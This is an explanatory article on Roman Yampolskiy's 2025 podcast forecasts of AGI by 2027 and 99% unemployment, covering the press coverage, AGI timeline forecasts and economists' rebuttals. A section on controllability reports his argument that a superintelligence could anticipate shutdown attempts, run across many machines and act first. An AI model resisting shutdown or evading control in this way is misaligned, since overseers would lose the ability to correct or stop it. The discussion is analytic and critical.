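# Roman Yampolskiy on The Diary of a CEO: AGI by 2027 and 99% unemployment by 2030

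## The interview and how it spread

On 4 September 2025, *The Diary of a CEO*, a British podcast in which the entrepreneur Steven Bartlett interviews guests, released a ninety-minute conversation with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy said that AI about as capable as a person was likely by 2027. He described a world with 99% unemployment a few years after that, and argued that nobody would be able to control the more powerful systems that would follow. Websites and magazines in Britain, the United States and India repeated the 99% figure within days. Most of them left out the qualification Yampolskiy had added almost immediately, that machines might be able to do the jobs without employers actually using them that way.

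Yampolskiy, a native of Riga, has worked at the University of Louisville in Kentucky since 2008 and founded a cybersecurity laboratory there. He was among the first researchers to use the term "AI safety" for the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. The episode's page, The Diary Of CEO's *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030* (2025), credits him with coining it in 2010. Shibu (2025), in Entrepreneur magazine's *AI Could Cause 99% of All Workers to Be Unemployed*, wrote more cautiously that he "claims to have coined" it in a 2011 article. He is best known for arguing that humans cannot control superintelligence. In 2024, the year before this interview, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century was 99.9%.

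The interview brought Yampolskiy a new, or at least much larger, audience. Bartlett's show has about 12 million subscribers on YouTube, Forbes put its monthly listeners at 50 million in December 2024, and Spotify ranked it second in the world among podcasts for 2026. It is less clear how many people watched this episode. *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030* (2023), an unofficial fan page, lists more than 14 million views, but its date for the interview is off by more than two years, so the count is weak evidence.

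### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work across many fields about as well as people. Definitions vary, and forecasts vary with them. In the interview, Yampolskiy used "superintelligence" to mean AI that is better than all humans in all domains. His 2027 date was for AGI, and his jobs forecast depends only on AGI and capable robots.

"Unemployment" is the more ambiguous word. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force (people working or looking for work) that has no job. The employment-population ratio is the share of all adults who have a job. The two measures give a similar picture of the job market in ordinary times but diverge at the extremes.

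In a hypothetical population of 1,000 adults, 600 have jobs and 25 are looking for one. The labour force is 625, the unemployment rate is 4% and the employment-population ratio is 60%. If machines took over 594 of the jobs and everyone who lost one kept looking for another, 619 of the 625 people in the labour force would be unemployed, a rate of 99%. If those 594 people gave up looking, as they well might when there were no jobs to find, they would leave the labour force. Of the 31 people still in it, 25 would be unemployed, a rate of about 81%. If those 25 gave up too, the unemployment rate would fall to zero, with six of the 1,000 adults at work. The employment-population ratio would be 0.6% in all three cases.

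A literal unemployment rate of 99% would require nearly everyone to keep searching for jobs that no longer exist. Yampolskiy presumably used "unemployment" loosely to mean the share of workers whose jobs have disappeared. The employment-population ratio better measures what he described.

### What he said

The forecast runs from roughly 10:20 to 11:50, in a part of the episode that the show labels "Prediction for 2027". Yampolskiy began with AGI, which he thought likely by that year. He said an employer could then use "a $20 subscription or a free model to do what an employee does", so hiring humans for most jobs would make no sense. Computer work would be automated first. *AI To Eliminate 99% Of Jobs By 2030* (2025), from the Indian broadcaster NDTV, quotes him as saying that humanoid robots were "maybe 5 years behind". He concluded that "in five years, all the physical labour can also be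 automated".

Yampolskiy then made the prediction that drew headlines, that the world was looking at unemployment at levels never seen before: "Not talking about 10% unemployment, which is scary, but 99%." The only jobs left would be those for which, for whatever reason, people prefer another human. "But anything else can be fully automated," he said. *AI expert says it's 'not a question' that AI will take over* (Burleigh, 2025), a report for Fortune, ends its quotation there.

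Yampolskiy immediately added, "It doesn't mean it will be automated in practice." Technology often exists without anyone deploying it, he said, giving the example of the videophone, which existed in the 1970s but, by his account, reached ordinary people only with the iPhone. People might therefore have "a lot more time with jobs", even if the capability to replace most humans in most occupations came very quickly.

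That answer contains one claim about capability, or what machines are technically able to do, and another about deployment, or what firms and households actually use them for. The sentences before and after the 99% figure are about capability, and both use the verb "can". The figure itself is about deployment, since nobody loses a job until an employer puts the machine to work. Yampolskiy conflated the two claims for a sentence and then separated them again. The most natural reading of the whole answer is that machines could soon replace about 99% of workers if every employer used them to the full, with no date for when employers would do so.

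Yampolskiy's videophone example allows for a very long delay. The iPhone went on sale in 2007, about thirty years or more after the devices he had in mind. A thirty-year lag from 2030 would put mass unemployment at around 2060. He did not say he expected AI to take that long, and he gave no other estimate of the lag.

Other parts of the interview, however, point towards actual job losses, and soon. Drivers and teachers often think they are irreplaceable. Burleigh quoted Yampolskiy as replying that whether machines could do such jobs was "not even a question", and that the question was how soon the worker would be fired. He also said that there was "no plan B", because retraining is pointless if all jobs go. A listener could reasonably conclude that he expected the losses and was unsure only about the timing.

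Even the year 2030 has to be inferred. Yampolskiy's next sentence began "So in five years", and five years from September 2025 is 2030, the year in the episode's title. If robots are instead five years behind an AGI that arrives in 2027, physical work becomes automatable in 2032. Shibu and NDTV both wrote that the labour market would collapse three years after AGI, which is the gap between 2027 and 2030.

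### The montage and the title

The episode opens with an introduction that runs to 2:41 and includes a montage of lines from the conversation, which the producers rearranged. In the montage, "In five years" leads into the sentence about unemployment, but in the conversation it belongs to the sentence about what physical work machines can do. The montage also leaves out the qualification. Someone who heard only the opening would think Yampolskiy predicted 99% unemployment in five years, which is a stronger claim than he made in his full answer.

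Windows Central's *AI expert Roman Yampolskiy warns of 99% job loss by 2030* includes both versions. Its lead quotation begins the same way as the montage: "In five years, we're looking at levels of unemployment we've never seen before." A second quotation, a few lines later, links the five years to robots and physical labour, as in the conversation itself. The article doesn't mention the videophones or include the words "in practice".

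The show promoted the interview with even firmer claims. In the description on The Diary Of A CEO's episode page, Yampolskiy "reveals how AI will take 99% of jobs", with no "can" or "could". The audio title includes "The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030" and mentions proof that we live in a simulation. The YouTube title, which heads the transcript at Sozai's *The AI Safety Expert*, also mentions the five jobs.

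When the conversation turned to which jobs would exist, Yampolskiy described a category, work that people want a human to do, and gave a few examples, but he never listed five jobs. *AI expert reveals the only jobs that will still exist in 2030* (Nair, 2025) reports the examples as a rich client who keeps a human accountant (Warren Buffett, he suggested, would not switch to AI) and buyers who pay extra for goods handmade in the United States. He called the first a "tiny subset" of the market and the second almost a fetish. When Bartlett asked about his own trade, Yampolskiy said a language model could read everything a guest had written and choose better questions.

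### The press

Nair's article for the British website LADbible and Shibu's for Entrepreneur appeared on the day of release. LADbible ran a second story the next day, about Yampolskiy's prediction that by 2045 progress would be too fast for people to follow. Business Insider had published its own report by 6 September, under the headline that AI "could leave 99% of workers unemployed by 2030". Windows Central credited that report as its source. NDTV published on 6 September and Fortune on 9 September. *He Coined the Term 'AI Safety'*, a later article in IBTimes UK, refers to events of January 2026.

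| Report | Date | Claim in the headline | Qualification about practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nair, LADbible | 4 September 2025 | Only some jobs "will still exist in 2030" | Kept, in the last paragraph |
| Shibu, Entrepreneur | 4 September 2025 | AI "could" leave 99% of workers unemployed in five years | Absent |
| NDTV | 6 September 2025 | AI "to eliminate" 99% of jobs by 2030 | Absent |
| Burleigh, Fortune | 9 September 2025 | AI "will take over all jobs" | Absent |
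| Windows Central | Undated | 99% job loss by 2030 | Absent |
| IBTimes UK | 2026 | "Your Job Has Five Years Left" | Kept, with the distinction spelled out |

LADbible, the least sober of these outlets, was the only one in the first week to include the qualification that the technology might exist for decades before anyone used it widely. Fortune and Entrepreneur left it out. Nair put it at the very end of the LADbible article, introduced by "Before we all reach panic stations", and the headline didn't mention it.

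The headlines also treat different quantities as one. NDTV's version has 99 per cent of *jobs* disappearing, which refers to positions that exist now, while Entrepreneur's has 99 per cent of *workers* unemployed. The first leads to the second only if no new jobs appear for those workers to take. Yampolskiy believes AI would automate the new jobs too, but that is a separate premise, and most economists would want to argue about it.

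Some outlets also changed the substance of what Yampolskiy said. Fortune's headline presented "80 hours a week of free time" as a consolation, and Burleigh wrote that Yampolskiy "sees an upside" in the shift. Yampolskiy had mentioned the hours in a series of worried questions about who would pay for everyone and what people with an "extra 60, 80 hours a week" would do for meaning. An Indian regional site, Northeast Herald, moved the loss of 99% of jobs up to 2027 in its headline. The article itself dates AGI to 2027 and puts the automation of physical labour five years away.

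Several reports compared the forecast with those of better-known figures. Shibu wrote that it "match[es]" them, and cited Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. Unemployment of 20% would be a severe crisis, but it is far below 99% and would leave four-fifths of the labour force in work. Burleigh pointed out this difference explicitly.

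### The second life of the quotations in 2026

The IBTimes UK article presents the forecast as new, although its quotations date from September 2025. Its headline has Yampolskiy saying "now" that jobs have five years left, and its opening describes up to 99% of jobs as at risk "within the next five years". A reader in 2026 who counts five years forward arrives at 2031 instead of 2030, with no sign that the five years began earlier. Each time an outlet reissues the forecast this way, its apparent deadline moves back.

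Yet this article also gives the clearest account of the qualification. It quotes Yampolskiy's words about practice and deployment nearly in full, though it credits them to KRON4, a San Francisco television station, instead of his answer to Bartlett. It then adds that the warning "is about capability, not a fixed deadline", which is a fair reading of the interview but contradicts the article's own headline. The article also describes four kinds of work that might survive: handmade goods, counselling, oversight of AI, and explaining AI to businesses. Handmade goods come up in the interview, but Yampolskiy didn't name the other three.

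The podcast published a 37-minute excerpt of the interview on 22 May 2026, The Diary Of CEO's *Most Replayed Moment* (2026). This time the full title ended in a question, "Will It Really Take All Jobs?", and the description referred to jobs that AI "might replace". Neither included the 99% figure or the five remaining jobs.

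## Yampolskiy's case: AGI, then robots, then uncontrollable superintelligence

Yampolskiy's argument about jobs starts with what he called a "drop-in employee", an AI system that can take over a job the way a new hire would. The employer gives it a login and the usual instructions and files, and the rest of the company carries on as before. Firms have usually needed years to reorganise their work around a new technology, and a drop-in employee would remove most of that delay.

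It would also be cheap. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, while a full-time worker on the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour earns about $15,000. An AI agent that worked all day would use far more computing power than a $20 subscription covers, so the real gap would be smaller. But as long as the machine costs less than the person, employers who keep human workers will struggle against competitors who replace them. Shibu quoted Yampolskiy as expecting "trillions of dollars" of "free labor".

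AGI by itself covers only work done on a computer. Humanoid robots extend the argument to physical work. Once software can plan and follow instructions as well as a person, all it lacks is a body with good enough hands. A robot built like a person could use existing stairs, tools and vehicles.

Yampolskiy argued that AGI is a worker, unlike earlier inventions, which were tools. This was his answer to the usual objection that people have heard such warnings before. When tractors put farm workers out of work, the workers' children found jobs in factories and offices that tractors couldn't do. AGI could do the new jobs too, perhaps before people had finished training for them, so he sees "no plan B". He pointed to recent career advice: workers were told to learn to code, and then, once AI could code, to learn to write prompts for it, which AI soon did better too.

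If a machine can do any job that a person can, then it can do any new job, more or less by definition. But AGI, as most people use the term, can do *most* intellectual work, not all of it, so new jobs could appear in whatever the machines still do badly. Many economists also disagree with Yampolskiy about whether a machine that can do a job is always the best choice for it.

That leaves work for which customers prefer a human. Yampolskiy's 99% implies that such work would employ about one worker in a hundred, but he gives no basis for that number. One per cent of the American labour force is about 1.7 million people, fewer than half the number of American schoolteachers. If parents insisted on human teachers, that alone would keep American unemployment below 99%.

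### Where 2027 came from

Yampolskiy took the 2027 date from prediction markets and the heads of the AI laboratories. Some of them had named that year, though not always for the kind of AGI his argument depends on.

The best-known forecasts come from Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions (it isn't strictly a market, since nobody stakes money). It has two main questions on AGI. The easier one, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system that can pass a typed conversation test, solve a set of reading puzzles, do well on a school-leaver's maths exam and learn an old Atari game. On 30 October 2025, eight weeks after the interview, the forecasters' median answer was 17 October 2027. The harder question adds a longer and more hostile conversation test, tougher exams and a robotics task, assembling a model car. Its median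 was June 2033, and forecasters gave a 25% chance of a date later than mid-2045.

So Yampolskiy's date matches the easier question, and a system could pass all of those tests without being able to hold down a job. Even the harder question is an imperfect test. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that the robotics task could keep a system from qualifying even if it was already good at remote work, while nothing in the definition requires long projects or new scientific ideas. The review also suggests that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually keen on AI. If so, even these enthusiasts expected to wait until 2033.

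The heads of the laboratories were closer to Yampolskiy, but not unanimous. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, which from April 2025 means by early 2030. Amodei had named 2027 as a possibility that January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was usually more cautious. He long held that AGI was at least five to ten years away, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that the year in the title had been their single most likely one, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

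Most of these forecasts have since moved towards Yampolskiy's. In October 2026 Hassabis said that he now expected AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). His standard for AGI is high, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed an "Einstein test" of whether a system given only the science known before 1901 can work out what Einstein published in 1905. Amodei and Elon Musk had predicted that human-level AI could arrive as early as 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The forecast date for the harder Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, came forward by more than three years in thirteen months.

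The boldest of the detailed forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. They changed their minds because METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up of that size had less than a 4% chance under even the group's most aggressive model. They wrote the update in a hurry, warned of possible modelling errors, and assumed that nobody deliberately slows down.

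At the other extreme is a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human. Of these definitions, this one is closest to a drop-in employee, though it allows a far higher price than $20 a month. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such a system before 2100 and, if it came, expected it in 2050.

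| Forecast | What it dates | Around the interview | Latest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question | A set of conversation, exam and game tests | October 2027 | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, harder question | Tougher tests, plus robotics | June 2033 | April 2030 |
| Hassabis, in Kanchwala | All human cognitive abilities | 2030 to 2035 | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI able to automate all white-collar work | No directly comparable figure | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
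| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than most professionals at nearly all desk work | No directly comparable figure | 2050 |

Definitions explain only some of the spread. The last two rows describe rather similar systems, but the dates are more than twenty years apart. The experts answered before the summer and autumn of 2026, and their short-range forecasts already looked slow. They expected that by the end of the year AI would manage, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person about 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

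In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Forecasters with strong records in geopolitics greatly underestimated the pace of progress, AI experts and Todd somewhat underestimated it, and company leaders overestimated it only a little. Events the leaders predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen. If the same stretch applied over longer periods, which Todd doesn't claim, a September 2025 forecast of AGI by the end of 2027 would come true between then and the summer of 2032. It therefore seems reasonable to treat Yampolskiy's date as early but no longer eccentric.

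Yampolskiy's AGI forecast may also be impossible to score. The 2026 edition of the *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could judge a year later whether the prediction was right. Yampolskiy's forecast has the same problem, and he made it worse by using "AGI" in two ways.

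### Five years from when?

Yampolskiy's five-year estimate for robots means 2030 if counted from the interview, or 2032 if counted from AGI in 2027. The 2030 date would put robots only three years after AGI, and he gave no reason why they would need three years.

Elsewhere in the interview, Yampolskiy said that today's systems already amount to AGI, which would reconcile the two counts. If AGI had arrived by 2025, robots five years behind it would arrive in 2030. But then he must have meant something stronger by "AGI" when he predicted it for 2027.

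The later date also shifts with the AGI forecast. Adding five years to Hassabis's latest estimate gives 2033 or 2034. Adding five years to the harder Metaculus date would be a mistake, because that question already requires a robot.

### The 60% and the twenty years

Yampolskiy also said that existing models could replace 60% of jobs but had not done so, and that he expected unemployment to rise gradually over twenty years. The coverage mostly left out these two statements.

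The 60% is Yampolskiy's rough guess at the share of jobs that machines could already do. American unemployment was a little over 4% when he said it, so if he was right, employers had barely begun to use machines that way. The 99% seems to be the same kind of number for a later date, the share of jobs that machines could do once the robots arrive.

Twenty years from the interview is 2045. If unemployment rose in a straight line from 4% to 99% over that time, it would climb by nearly five percentage points a year and reach about 28% in 2030. That would be worse than in the United States during the Great Depression, but far below 99%. This is only an illustration, because Yampolskiy named neither a path nor an end point.

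His statements therefore best fit the reading that machines will be *able* to do nearly all work by about 2030, and that people will lose their jobs over the following decade or two. His remark that the only question was how soon a worker would be fired sounds more urgent than that, and so does "no plan B". But 99% actual unemployment in 2030 contradicts both the twenty years and his qualification about practice.

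Metaculus, whose AGI dates resemble Yampolskiy's, doesn't support his forecast of 99% unemployment either. On the site, 28 forecasters have estimated the US employment-population ratio five years after AGI. Their median is 39.7%, compared with roughly 60% today, which would mean losing about a third of jobs. The lower end of their range, 17.7%, would be catastrophic but would still leave far more people working than Yampolskiy predicts. This is weak evidence because there are so few forecasters.

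### Why superintelligence would come quickly

AI research is intellectual work. A system that does it as well as people do can help build a better system, which can then build an even better one. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it is why Yampolskiy expects superintelligence to follow AGI almost at once.

Others also expect a short gap, though not quite as short. Besides Anthony's question, Metaculus has one on how long superintelligence will take to arrive after weakly general AI. The median forecast was 33 months in October 2025 and 28 months in the second half of 2026. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson that gives a date rather than a gap, placing superintelligence about a year after November 2026 if better software alone can sustain the acceleration.

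The other date in the interview, 2045, comes from Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who chose it for the "singularity" in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil meant the point after which technical change is too fast for people to follow. Yampolskiy repeated the date, and LADbible's second story presented the prediction as his. It fits poorly with his own timetable, because if AGI comes in 2027 and superintelligence soon after, change would become too fast to follow long before 2045.

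The gradual loss of jobs has the same difficulty. A labour market can take twenty years to adjust only if nothing larger happens meanwhile, and Yampolskiy thinks something much larger will happen early in that period.

### Why he thinks nobody could control it

Yampolskiy says that controlling superintelligence indefinitely is impossible, not just difficult. He gives several arguments for this, some better than others.

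One of Yampolskiy's arguments is that people can't fully predict a superintelligence. If you could work out every move a chess champion would make, you could play as well as the champion. Likewise, people who could foresee everything a superintelligence would do would have to be as intelligent as it is. You can sometimes predict the outcome, such as the champion winning, without knowing how it will come about. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can list in advance the dangerous things such a system might do and block them.

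Yampolskiy also does not think anyone could simply switch off a superintelligence. He compared it to a computer virus or the Bitcoin network, which run on many machines at once and can't be stopped by shutting down any one of them. He argued that a system smarter than its operators would also expect them to try to switch it off, and could act first.

Yampolskiy makes the more formal case in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He asks what "control" could mean, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even on a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over when that is safe. An "aligned" car guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the car doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because it has decided that exercise would do them good.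 The better the car gets at avoiding the harm a literal order could cause, the less the passenger decides. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't have both complete safety and complete control.

He also uses a paradox to argue that no machine can follow every possible instruction. A perfectly obedient machine that is told to disobey will disobey whether it follows the order or refuses it. This is correct, but it proves very little. Nobody needs a machine that can obey a self-contradictory order, and the paradox has no bearing on whether a machine would obey an order to shut down.

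The argument from verification is stronger. Computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will behave in a given way. A system that learns and rewrites itself is even harder to verify, because a check made today may not apply to tomorrow's version. Yampolskiy's 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, adds that a complete explanation of how a very large system reached a decision would be too long for a person to understand, and that any explanation short enough to understand would leave out things that mattered.

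The main objection is that these results rule out a guarantee covering all possible systems, which doesn't show that every system will escape control. No procedure can check every program, but engineers do prove that particular programs work correctly, usually because they wrote them with the proof in mind. In principle, developers could do the same with AI by giving up some capability and choosing designs that people can inspect.

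Yampolskiy writes in reply that the best people can hope for is "*Safer AI*", which is not safe enough when the risk is human extinction. Control has to hold for every superintelligence that anyone builds, for as long as such systems exist, and a single failure may be enough to cause extinction.

If the chance of a fatal failure is 1% a year, the total risk is about 63% over a century and approaches certainty over a long enough period. The 99.9% risk within a century that Yampolskiy gave in 2024 would correspond to a steady 6.7% a year. But if the chance is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, as people learn and better-tested systems take over the work, the total never reaches 2%. So "indefinite control is impossible" follows only if the danger doesn't shrink fast enough, and no theorem about programs can settle whether it will. Yampolskiy has a good case that nobody can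 *guarantee* control, but a much weaker one that humanity will certainly lose it.

A more modest version of his worry is now common among the people building these systems. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast released on 6 December 2026 that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he also said things people can't understand "may also be harder for us to control", and that he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well. He wants limits on how fast and how far it goes and evidently thinks they could work, whereas Yampolskiy argues that control is impossible.

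### What he has said since

Yampolskiy has not changed his view of the larger danger. In June 2026 he gave a long interview to the American channel VladTV. Its headline, *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity*, repeats his figure from 2024. According to the channel's summary, he called for a moratorium on some kinds of superintelligence research until adequate safety measures exist.

The summary is milder on jobs than anything he told Bartlett. According to the summary, he acknowledges that new opportunities may emerge and warns that the transition could be disruptive if governments and institutions fail to prepare. This is hard to reconcile with "no plan B", since there is little point in preparing for a transition that leads to no jobs. But the channel chose the wording, and a vague summary is weak evidence that he changed his mind. It doesn't include the 99% figure or a new date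 for AGI.

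## How economists and other critics answer

No well-known economist seems to have replied to the episode itself. One of the few direct written replies came from Olaf Huiting, a student at RSM, the business school in Rotterdam. He argued in a blog post that "adoption speed matters" because a technology can exist long before everyone uses it. Yampolskiy had already made this point, but Huiting took the 99% figure from Shibu's article in Entrepreneur, which left it out.

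Economists have said a lot about forecasts of this kind, usually about Dario Amodei's. Most of their arguments also apply to Yampolskiy's.

### New work

The oldest objection is that the amount of work in an economy isn't fixed. Economists call the belief that it is fixed the lump-of-labour fallacy. When a machine makes something cheaper, people buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and somebody has to do the extra work.

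David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, used this argument in May 2026 when he called the AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy". According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, George cites farm machinery, which eliminated about a third of American jobs. He also cites the spreadsheet, which put about a million bookkeepers out of work, while the country gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. Lichtenberg points out that the firm has invested billions in AI and would suffer from a public backlash against the technology.

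Ezra Klein, in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen*, adds the Jevons paradox, named after a British economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Cheaper accounting might likewise lead people to want more of it. But the paradox concerns demand for whatever has become cheap. If AI does the accounts, people may well want far more AI accounting, and human accountants gain only if some of the extra work still needs them.

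Yampolskiy argues that there is "no plan B" because he expects AI to do the new work too. Korinek and Suh (2024) make this argument more carefully in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide jobs into very small tasks, such as reading a text or deciding whether to try again. A new occupation combines old tasks in a new way. Prompt engineering, for example, requires people to define what they want, write it down, read the result and judge it, all of which people did long before chatbots. A machine that can do every one of these small tasks can therefore do a new job as soon as the job exists.

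History can't settle this disagreement, because it has no example of full automation. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, made this point on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Even where machines do the final step, people work further up the supply chain. In American computers and electronics, capital earns only about half of the value across the whole chain. So the historical record is good evidence that partial automation creates work for people, but much weaker evidence about the effects of a machine that can do everything.

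### Comparative advantage

Under the principle of comparative advantage, a producer that is worse at everything can still gain by doing the work in which its disadvantage is smallest. People would therefore still have something to do even if AI were better at every job.

Suppose an AI can make 100 units of good A or 10 units of good B in an hour, while a person can make one unit of either. To make one unit of B, the AI gives up ten units of A, while the person gives up only one. The AI's time is better used making A, so the person can usefully make B.

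How much that person earns depends on the price of AI time. If AI time rents for $200 an hour, the AI makes B for $20 a unit. Nobody will pay a person more than that for the same product, so the person can earn at most $20 an hour. If AI time falls to $5 an hour, B costs 50 cents a unit and the person can earn at most 50 cents an hour. Their comparative advantage hasn't changed, but their maximum wage has fallen by 97.5%.

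The principle therefore ensures that people have something useful to do, but not that they earn a living wage. In this example, the wage ceiling falls below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 once AI time costs less than $72.50 an hour. An employer covered by the law would then lose money by hiring the person, who would be unemployed rather than poorly paid.

However, 50 cents would buy more than it does now. If people bought only A and B, an hour's work would still buy one unit of B or ten of A. But workers would struggle to afford things that don't get cheaper along with AI, such as land. A rent of $1,000 a month takes 50 hours of work at $20 an hour but 2,000 hours at 50 cents, which is more than the roughly 730 hours in a month.

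The economist Brian Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, used comparative advantage to argue against a widely read scenario of 10% unemployment. As some kinds of work get cheaper, he wrote, "relative prices shift all over the place" and new comparative advantages appear. His argument is a good reason to doubt that people would run out of useful things to do, but it doesn't guarantee them any minimum level of pay.

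Yampolskiy could accept all this and point to his $20 subscription. Even at a hundred times that price, or $2,000 for 160 hours of work, AI time would cost $12.50 an hour, and the person making B could earn at most $1.25 an hour. In Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, Anton Korinek, Suh's co-author, similarly accepts that people might keep a comparative advantage in some niches, but warns that very cheap AI could push their wages below what they can live on.

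### What economic models of AGI find

Korinek and Suh modeled what happens to wages as machines become able to do more tasks. Wages rise at first because machines take over the easier tasks and people concentrate on the rest, which the economy needs more of as everything else becomes plentiful. Eventually there are too many people for the tasks that only people can do. Some then have to do tasks that machines can also do, and everyone's wage falls to what it costs to use a machine for those tasks.

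This can happen well before machines can do everything. With Korinek and Suh's starting amounts of capital and labour, their formula gives a turning point when machines can do about 82% of tasks. Saving and investment delay it, because a larger stock of machines makes people relatively scarce again.

They simulated several futures. If machines can do all tasks within five years, wages collapse after about three. If it takes 20 years, wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before the 20 years are up. In a third simulation, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of difficult tasks, and wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year. If the difficult tasks never run out and automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever.

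With this model's parameters, the wage "collapse" is a fall to about 36% of the starting level, where the wage then stays. Meanwhile the economy grows by 18% a year, so output doubles roughly every four years, and workers get almost none of the increase.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about labour's share of income. He assumes that enough computing power can replicate any human work, and that computing power keeps growing. A person's wage then can't exceed the cost of the computing needed to replicate their work. The $20 ceiling above is an example of this limit. Total income grows with computing power while wages stay capped, so labour's share approaches zero. In Patel's round figures, that share is about 60% today.

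Restrepo also explains why comparative advantage doesn't reserve any essential work for people. In the textbook case, two countries of similar size specialise and trade. If one country is enormous, it makes both goods itself and sets both prices. AI is like the enormous country. People can still make one of the goods, but AI can make it too, and the cost of AI determines that good's price.

Restrepo sounds much more optimistic about total wages than Korinek and Suh do. He proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it if labour and computing are the only scarce resources. He reasons that workers could always set up a zone without AGI and carry on as they were. If they also needed land or energy, they would have to outbid the AGI economy for it, and the proof would no longer hold.

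The two results are compatible because the papers use different baselines. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing. Korinek and Suh start with an economy that already has plenty of capital, which makes workers scarce and well paid. With no capital, the wage in their model is the same as after full automation. So workers may be no worse off than people with no machines, but still earn less than they do today.

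Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo's paper argues most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Restrepo wrote only that much of today's work "may never be automated". He also found that such work wouldn't bring rising wages, since people would be left doing it because they were cheaper than the computing needed to replace them. He discloses that he has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

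A short reply, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), changes one assumption, supposing that physical tasks take far more computing than mental ones. In that case, people could keep doing essential physical work for a long time, and labour's share of income would stay above zero. This matters for Yampolskiy because he allows only five years for robots to catch up.

Neither model can produce 99% unemployment, or any unemployment, because in both the wage falls until employers have a use for everyone. A person's work may be worth very little in these models, but mass joblessness would require something else, such as a minimum wage or benefits that pay more than work does.

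### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI is a "normal technology" and will spread through the economy over decades. Lichtenberg groups them with the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in late 2024 that AI would be ready to take over or heavily assist with only about 5% of jobs within ten years. One reason to expect delay is that AI systems are unreliable. Another is that companies have to reorganise, which they rarely do quickly.

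There are good precedents for slow adoption. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. By 1920, telephone companies had the technology to replace their operators, but they took about 20 years to do so, according to Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago who spoke alongside Trammell on Patel's podcast. Most of the operators found other work, usually for less money.

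Jobs also contain more than the tasks that machines do well. Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* reports this argument from two people who sell AI. James Manyika of Google said that automating a task is much easier than automating a job, and Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, said that the "last mile" of human work would be hard to automate.

Yampolskiy partly concedes the point with his videophone example, but the drop-in AI employee he describes would spare firms most of the reorganising. This is a fair reply for desk work, if AI ever becomes reliable enough to fill that role.

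Even if a perfect robot existed tomorrow, somebody would have to build enough of them. A billion humanoids in five years would mean 200 million a year, roughly twice the world's annual output of motor vehicles. Physical work would therefore take much longer to automate than Yampolskiy's timetable suggests.

The argument that AI is unreliable has held up less well. Lichtenberg's May 2026 article cited the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects. The best systems had matched human professionals only 2.5% of the time. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its newest model scored 41.3%. Slow adoption now depends more on how firms behave and how fast factories can build robots than on the software's limits.

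### Work that people want a person to do

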